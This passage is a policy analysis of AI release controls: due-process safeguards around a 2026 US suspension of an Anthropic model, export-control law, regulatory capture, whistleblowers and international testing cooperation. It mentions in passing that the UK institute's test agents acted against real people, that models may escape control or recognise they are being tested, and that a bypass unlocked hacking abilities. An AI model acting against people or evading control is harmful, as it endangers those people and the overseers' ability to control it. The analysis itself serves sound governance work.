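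For AI, this might mean that an agency had 30 days to test a model and had to allow its release or sue. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a permit scheme for events in Chicago's parks did not need the *Freedman* protections, because the scheme did not consider what speakers said. The scheme still needed clear standards and access to the courts. A licensing scheme that tested only a model's hacking ability might be treated the same way. A legislature could avoid the uncertainty by including all three *Freedman* protections, and Mark and Scher think a licensing law with adequate procedures would probably survive.

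### How the June suspension compares

In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It said a law should set out how officials use this power, and that the process should be "transparent, fair, clear" and based on technical evidence. In its view, the June action did not meet these standards.

| Safeguard | What happened in June 2026 | Met? |
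|---|---|---|
| Authority in statute | The letter cited export law, which may not cover online access | Doubtful |
| Published criteria | The government had published none | No |
| Notice | Officials gave a 90-minute warning, then an order with immediate effect | Barely |
| Reasons | The letter named a general risk but gave no evidence | Partly |
| A chance to answer | The two sides talked for several hours | Partly |
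| A deadline | The order applied "until further notice" | No |
| Proportionality | It covered every foreigner everywhere, including Anthropic's own staff | No |
| Independent appeal | The internal appeal went to Lutnick's subordinate, and court review was narrow | No |
| Expiry unless renewed | The order had no end date, and Lutnick kept the right to reimpose it | No |
| Protection of secrets | The government did not publish the bypass | Yes |

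The dispute over authority is about what counts as an "export". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who sends a question to Fable 5 never receives its weights or source code, so Anthropic has not released the technology to anyone. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The government could reply that users can extract a model's skills through distillation. But the rules for foreigners inside the United States don't count giving them object code, the form of a program that computers run, as an export, even though experts can sometimes work out the source code from it.

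Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, makes the government's case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use product they exist for. Rozenshtein also considers the order's legal framework plausible on its face, since a model's answers might be controlled technical information. But he points out that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the controls already covered it.

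According to the Bloomberg report carried by News Times, Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary, while the Reuters report in Dawn says he cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models. Both can be right, because the letter named a danger without explaining how these models created it. Anthropic says officials gave it evidence only verbally.

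Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) includes questions about whether officials had tested all models against the same standard, who could restore access and on what criteria. A fair order would give the company most of these answers. Kessler later told Congress that no other department had formally reviewed the order, according to S&P Global. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, so an application from Anthropic would have faced more scrutiny than the order requiring the licence.

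There is a serious security case for acting without these safeguards. If a bypass does unlock powerful hacking abilities, ten days' notice gives attackers ten days to use it. Publishing the reasons could show attackers how it works, and detailed criteria could also help foreign intelligence services. Administration officials believed they faced this situation in June, and had already asked Anthropic to withdraw the model.

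American law has long allowed officials to act first and hold the hearing later. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago seize poultry it considered rotten without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards. The need for speed therefore justifies postponing some safeguards, but not dropping them. The emergency might excuse the short notice on 12 June, but it doesn't explain the lack of written evidence, independent review or an end date over the next 18 days. Secrecy was also a weak reason for withholding the evidence from Anthropic, because the company says it had already reviewed what it believed was the report behind the order.

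### Proposals for a fairer power

Two days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a legal power to block dangerous models. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would let an agency use this power on four grounds: the developer hadn't completed the required reports or evaluations, its evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, the evaluator had too little time or access, or an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe.

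One option the framework suggests for limiting the agency's power is to make the agency go to court to impose a remedy. In an emergency, the agency could restrict a model immediately, but the restriction would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. This is close to what *Freedman* requires. The framework also suggests barring the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. The agency might then be unable to respond if CAISI found a danger that the developer and its evaluator had missed, unless the government had taken over the evaluator's role.

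OpenAI's proposal from the same month is milder. The Institute for Security and Technology points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that the proposed evaluator could not block a release, and that most of what the scheme would need, including definitions of its thresholds, doesn't exist yet.

The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict models. It wants any such restriction to be subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override, whichever law the president relies on. This would close the gap that export law leaves. The override is the weakest of the three safeguards. Under a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, Congress can reverse an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto, so an override would usually need two-thirds of both chambers. An order that lapsed unless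 Congress renewed it would avoid this problem, but a dangerous model might then return because Congress was deadlocked. A judge who had to approve each renewal could act faster and look at the evidence.

De Mooy proposes a time limit on pre-release reviews. Once it expired, the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power. Every review would end in one of a few defined outcomes, with written reasons and a right of appeal to a different authority. The government would publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided.

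If a developer may release its model when officials miss the review deadline, officials cannot block the model by doing nothing, but the developer could benefit from answering their questions slowly. The review period should therefore start only when the testers have the access they need. Officials may also rush decisions as the deadline approaches, as American drug reviewers may have done.

### Favouritism and capture

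The same discretion can let politicians reward friends and punish critics, or let the companies under review gain so much influence that the rules end up serving them, which is known as regulatory capture.

There were reasons to suspect favouritism in the June order. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump's Anthropic Ban Is Lawless*, the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, and Anthropic sued, arguing that the designation violated its rights to free speech and due process. *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026) calls the Pentagon's actions unconstitutional retaliation. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking capabilities.

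This evidence is suggestive but circumstantial. The warning came from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic with little reason to harm it. Officials lifted the order within three weeks, and they also asked OpenAI to limit a launch. But when an order has no published criteria, even an honest government can't show that it would have treated a competitor the same way.

The executive order creates a risk of capture because it tells officials to design the review framework with AI developers and, as Just Security points out, mentions no other outside group. Developers also help choose the "trusted partners" who get new models early. According to De Mooy, about 100 organisations had such access by August, under criteria the government has not published. A large developer could steer early access towards its own customers, and a small competitor might not know whom to ask.

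The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that Amodei's warnings conveniently hurt Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic's proposed framework would cover only developers with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending, so it would spare most start-ups. But a company that helps write the test may still find it easier to pass than its competitors do.

Some rules limit both risks without revealing test items or software flaws. Anthropic's framework would hold models of equal capability to the same standard and let developers challenge unequal treatment in court. It also suggests that government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, so that neither officials nor developers choose who evaluates a model. Congress could also require a public list of trusted partners with the reasons for each choice and a record of meetings between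 officials and companies, and bar officials from deciding cases in which they or their families have money at stake.

### Staff, auditors and the public

Safeguards for companies don't help if regulators never learn of a problem, and employees and auditors are the most likely to know of one. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had made departing staff sign agreements never to criticise the company, under threat of losing shares they had earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after public criticism.

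California's SB 53 bars developers from punishing staff who report catastrophic dangers and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. An engineer on another team would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, and outside auditors are not covered because they are not employees. Anthropic's framework would extend protection to contractors and let evaluators publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about the developer's conduct during the review.

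The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors as well as employees, and if a company dismisses someone who has made a report, the company must prove it had another reason.

Users have weaker rights. Legion LegalTech, the Californian company that lost access to Fable 5, sued on 23 June, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers under export law. It had a contract for the model, so it could point to a direct loss. An article in Lawfare suggests that in a dispute over chip exports, even customers facing delays or higher prices could sue. But Legion dropped its case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no court ruled on whether the order was legal.

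Short orders often escape review in this way. When designers of 3D-printed guns challenged export controls on their files, the government argued that the case was moot because the controls had ended (*Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al*, US District Court for the Western District of Texas, 2023). Legion would have had a good answer to that argument, because the Supreme Court held in 2024 that the government can't end a case merely by reversing its decision if it might make the same decision again, and Lutnick had expressly kept the right to reimpose the order on Anthropic.

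People who fear that a model is too dangerous have even less chance of challenging its approval in an American court. In 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the regulator's relaxed rules for an abortion drug because the doctors who brought it neither prescribed nor used the drug. A member of the public who objected to an AI model's approval would probably face the same obstacle, while the developer could sue over a refusal. This gives an agency that wants to avoid lawsuits a reason to approve. In the EU, anyone who believes a company has broken the AI Act can complain to a national authority, which must take the complaint into account but doesn't have to act on it.

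## Cooperation between countries

Courts and appeals work within one legal system, but a model on servers in Virginia can answer users in nearly every country. Kenya's government has no part in approving that model, even though criminals could use it to defraud Kenyans. If Kenya required its own test, dozens of other governments could do the same.

If five countries each need 30 days to test a model and they take turns, the last one finishes after 150 days, by which time the model may have lost its lead. If they all test at the same time, they finish in 30 days, but five teams have sensitive access at once. If each team independently has a 2% chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98^5, or nearly 10%. A second team is still valuable because it can find faults the first one misses. If two teams work independently and each has a 60% chance of finding a fault, the chance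 that at least one finds it is 84%.

A country with stricter requirements than others may have to wait for new products. Google launched its chatbot Bard in about 180 countries in May 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July, after Ireland's privacy regulator said it had not received enough information. The EU's market was too big for Google to stay away for long, but a small country has less bargaining power. Developers could also train their models in a more lenient country, and the strict country would still face the risks.

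Governments can cooperate in at least six ways. The table runs from the weakest form to the strongest.

| Form of cooperation | What a country must trust | What secrecy prevents | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared methods | That other testers' advice is sound | Publishing the most dangerous test items | One published guide |
| Joint tests | Its partners' skill and security | Using classified tests or unreleased models widely | Three multinational exercises, and some British-American tests |
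| Exchange of results | That partners will pass on bad news about their own companies | Sharing trade secrets and unrepaired flaws | Case by case |
| Common standards | That the standard measures the right things | Putting classified thresholds in a public document | Standards for managing AI, but not for dangerous capabilities |
| Mutual recognition | Foreign regulators' judgement | Seeing the evidence behind a certificate | No agreement publicly known for frontier models |
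| A body that certifies countries | The body's neutrality and its members' willingness to enforce | Inspecting the leading developers | Proposed |

### The network of government institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that the network took its present name after a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, when Britain became its coordinator. Dropping "safety" from the name suits the network, which compares ways of measuring models and does not decide whether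 anyone may release them.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran its first joint exercise in November 2024. It tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on general knowledge, several languages and whether it invented facts when answering from a supplied text. The published lessons are about testing rather than Llama itself. According to the network, members recorded their methods, ran the tests on two software platforms and discussed how differences in method affected the results.

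The second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) reports that Singapore, Japan and Britain led it. The teams gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, as did the reliability of grading the answers with another model. One country would struggle to do this work alone because the tests need fluent speakers of each language who also understand local law and slang.

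The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) explains that the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests. Again, the teams mainly aimed to improve their methods. The United States helped lead the first exercise but does not appear in the published lists of participants for the other two, which is a serious gap because so many frontier developers are American.

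Members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, drawing out a model's full ability, recording settings and finding errors. These details matter when countries compare results because even a prompt's format can change a model's score.

However, two teams that use the same benchmarks and prompts will tend to miss the same faults, which lowers their combined chance of finding one from 84% towards the 60% that either would have alone. Institutes could avoid this by agreeing on a common core of tests and each keeping some tests private.

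Evaluators will probably have to keep some tests private. Canada's institute argues that they should be as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method, but accepts that they should withhold datasets about weapons and hacking, along with what they learn about jailbreaks. So the tests that matter most to national security are the hardest to share. Qiao and colleagues list the sharing of risk information across borders among the most evident gaps in the 24 countries they assessed.

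### The dispute over early access

Britain and the United States have cooperated more closely than the network as a whole. Their institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release in late 2024 and assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 together in July 2026.

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) until American officials had tested them. It wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* (Kelly, 2026) adds that this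 was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI. It is unclear whether the earlier case had the same cause.

The security argument has some merit, since a model that can break into networks becomes more dangerous as more people get access to it, and AISI had paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after its own test agents acted against real people. But making AISI wait delays the discovery of faults. Its work on ChatGPT took about three months of attacks and repairs, which would be hard to fit between the end of an American review and a launch.

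The Trump administration had reversed the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited by Reuters in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. If the report is right, the restriction lasted only a few weeks, though the administration could make the request again.

AISI therefore had access only as long as both the developers and their home government allowed it. American officials could interrupt that access without a new law. The June suspension, which cut off users worldwide, had already given both companies a reason to take the government's requests seriously.

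A British law requiring access would have helped against a developer that simply preferred not to cooperate, but it could have left OpenAI and Anthropic facing contradictory demands if the US government had used export controls to forbid the transfer. The companies would probably have obeyed the US government, because it could shut down their products. A written agreement between the two governments would suit Britain better, if it let both institutes test at the same time and required either side to give notice and reasons before withdrawing access.

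Most countries are in a weaker bargaining position than Britain because they have no comparable institute. A country without its own frontier developer can still test open-weight models, but usually only after their public release.

### Talks between the United States and China

Rival governments are unlikely to share models if allies find it hard to do so. They may still share some methods, because neither side wants criminals to get help with hacking or biological weapons.

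Donald Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met three times between May and November 2026. At the first summit, in Beijing, the two delegations discussed a protocol on best practices for keeping powerful models away from "non-state bad actors", according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that in September the two countries agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November.

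In a speech on 10 November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be the weakest form of cooperation in the table, since each country would still test its own models and decide for itself.

Nobody has announced an agreement on testing since then. At the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, Xi called for coordination on safety while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent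 says* (2026). The article mentions no commitment on testing. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The incident channel is also vague. Officials have not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026). An alert works only if a government is willing to admit that one of its models has escaped control or helped an attacker. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes mistrust and accusations of AI theft as obstacles, though the experts it cites see room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management.

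Exchanging methods could still be useful. China's filing tests leave out biological weapons and malware, which American and British testers know well, while Chinese testers have experience of checking hundreds of services cheaply. But a government that shares a detailed test for hacking ability may also show the other side how to attack. The governments could start with less sensitive subjects, such as how many attempts a test should include or how to tell whether a model recognises that it is being tested.

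### Common standards

An international standard lets countries compare companies without sharing a model. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system. To meet them, a company has to assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its AI, audit its own procedures and correct failures. An outside certifier can check whether it does.

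ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for organizations that certify AI management systems. It covers what their auditors need to know about AI and how they should plan an audit, and it supplements a general standard for bodies that certify management systems. National accreditation bodies check certifiers against such standards. For established management standards, accreditation bodies also evaluate one another, so that a customer in Germany can rely on a certificate issued in South Korea.

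ISO/IEC 42001 certification can work across borders because auditors examine a developer's procedures. It provides little evidence of whether a model is dangerous. A developer could hold a valid certificate and release a model that helps people break into hospital computer systems, if it had followed its own process for assessing the risk. For this reason, the European standards bodies are writing a separate quality management standard for the AI Act.

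Countries do not agree on which models a common standard should cover. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 20 jurisdictions, 17 of which define general-purpose AI. Fifteen of those define it with a written description or by the kind of content a model produces. Only the EU and South Korea combine a property of the model itself with a numerical threshold, and their thresholds differ. The jurisdictions mostly address the same subjects but differ on nearly everything else.

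### Mutual recognition

Under mutual recognition, countries accept each other's tests or certificates instead of repeating the work. Article 39 of the EU's AI Act allows assessment bodies outside the EU to do the work of notified bodies if their country has an agreement with the EU. Under such an agreement, a laboratory in Seoul could assess a face recognition system against European rules without Korea having to copy the Act or the EU having to accept Korean law as equivalent.

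Experience with medicines suggests that even this limited kind of recognition can take a long time. The EU and the United States agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's inspections of drug factories. They began doing so only in 2017, and American officials did not finish assessing all the EU member states' inspectorates until 2019. Each side still decides for itself whether to approve a drug.

Countries could share the results of AI tests and still decide separately which systems to allow. Britain and Japan could both accept a technical result showing whether an agent completed a simulated attack on a company's network, but reasonably differ on the political choice of how much risk justifies blocking its release. Sharing the result would save time, but a government would need to know which version the foreign team tested and with what safeguards, and a secret report might not disclose this.

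Aviation authorities around the world relied heavily on the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) flawed certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. After the aircraft's second crash, China, the EU and others grounded it before the United States did. The European regulator then did its own review and cleared the aircraft about two months after the FAA. Other countries could overrule an approval they had accepted because they had kept the necessary experts and legal powers, but few governments have comparable expertise in frontier AI.

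### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies or models. Its inspectors would check whether each country had adopted agreed minimum standards and could enforce them. National regulators would license developers, review their models and supervise large data centres.

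Certified countries would then restrict trade with the rest. They would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, and could also stop exporting advanced chips to it. A stronger version would require countries to impose these restrictions to be certified themselves. A government that wanted to spare an uncertified ally would have to change its law and risk losing its certificate, so enforcement would not depend on a new decision each time.

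Aviation is one of the two main models for cooperation between countries on AI certification and auditing. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards and audits how well countries supervise their airlines. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also assesses countries against those standards and can bar the airlines of a country that falls short. The other model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering and publishes lists of countries with weak controls.

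Trager and colleagues report that the share of countries complying with the FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. This is good evidence that pressure on countries can change their laws, but weaker evidence that it reduces crime, which they acknowledge is hard to measure. They also note that worldwide aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 despite an enormous increase in passengers. Better engines, radar and weather forecasts must explain much of that improvement.

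#### Verification

Leaving inspection to national regulators protects developers' secrets. Foreign inspectors would not need to enter OpenAI's offices or read its code, access that the United States would almost certainly refuse. But this approach also makes cheating harder to detect. A foreign inspector could confirm that a country had a capable regulator and a strict law without learning that officials had quietly excused a favoured company from the tests.

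The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so a government could move a dangerous project into its military. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that some checks would miss large non-public deployments, such as systems for cyberattacks, and that verification is only as strong as its weakest part. An audit every few years would not stop a state that was willing to spend billions of dollars to evade an agreement, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes a state might be.

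Technology could eventually help, for example with chips that record how much computation they perform. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that international proposals tend to depend on tools that are not yet reliable enough, including such chips and cryptographic proofs of how a developer trained a model.

#### Enforcement

Import restrictions on products made with uncertified AI would be hard to enforce. Customs officers can identify an aircraft, but they can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a washing machine. They would have to rely on companies' records, and businesses use AI so widely that a complete record could be very long. Trager and colleagues think trade law would probably permit the restrictions, because it has exceptions for safety and national security, but their legality would depend partly on whether a less restrictive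 measure was available.

Excluding a large AI power would also hurt the countries that excluded it. If the United States stayed outside the scheme, as Trump's opposition to global rules suggests it would for now, the scheme's members would have to turn away a vast range of American goods and services, which few would do. The scheme must therefore either include the United States from the start or begin with a smaller group that applies its rules to only a few products.

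Chips are easier to control than software, but the United States already restricts China's access to them and is not offering to restore it in exchange for certification. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of the Nvidia chips they are allowed to buy because they are trying to build their own, though he thinks they are many years behind. If they succeed, threatening to withhold chips will no longer be effective.

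*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) calls the level of computation at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point". As dangerous abilities take less compute, more groups can develop them and inspectors have more places to watch. Trager and colleagues gave 10^24 FLOP as an example of a licensing threshold and expected it to need adjusting. The organisation could keep lowering the threshold, but at some point it would be trying to supervise ordinary university laboratories.

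#### Countries without AI developers

Under the scheme, a country with no frontier developer would get some assurance about imported models. If it could not afford a regulator, the organisation could inspect the country's companies on its behalf. ICAO has done similar work. After a 2016 audit found problems in Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States helped train Kyrgyz officials.

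A poor country would have little influence over the standards. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving seats on the board for the leading AI states, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear powers, while keeping a voice for others. Without reserved seats, powerful states might refuse to join. But a poor country could then lose access to chips for failing to meet standards that richer countries wrote, even if it had never produced a dangerous model.

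In a 2021 study for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that being placed on the Financial Action Task Force's "grey list" reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. To avoid similar damage, AI certification would need to give countries a long preparation period and free technical help.

#### Open-weight models

Trade restrictions are weakest against open-weight models, because anyone can copy one without buying anything. If China were uncertified, a member country could forbid its banks to use Kimi K3, and large banks would probably obey, but a criminal could still download it. A small software company could also alter the model slightly and present it as its own, leaving officials to work out where it came from.

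The developer's home country has the best chance to act, because it can require a review before the developer publishes the weights. A group of allies that excluded China could coordinate their releases, but they could not stop a Chinese developer from publishing a more dangerous model than any of theirs.
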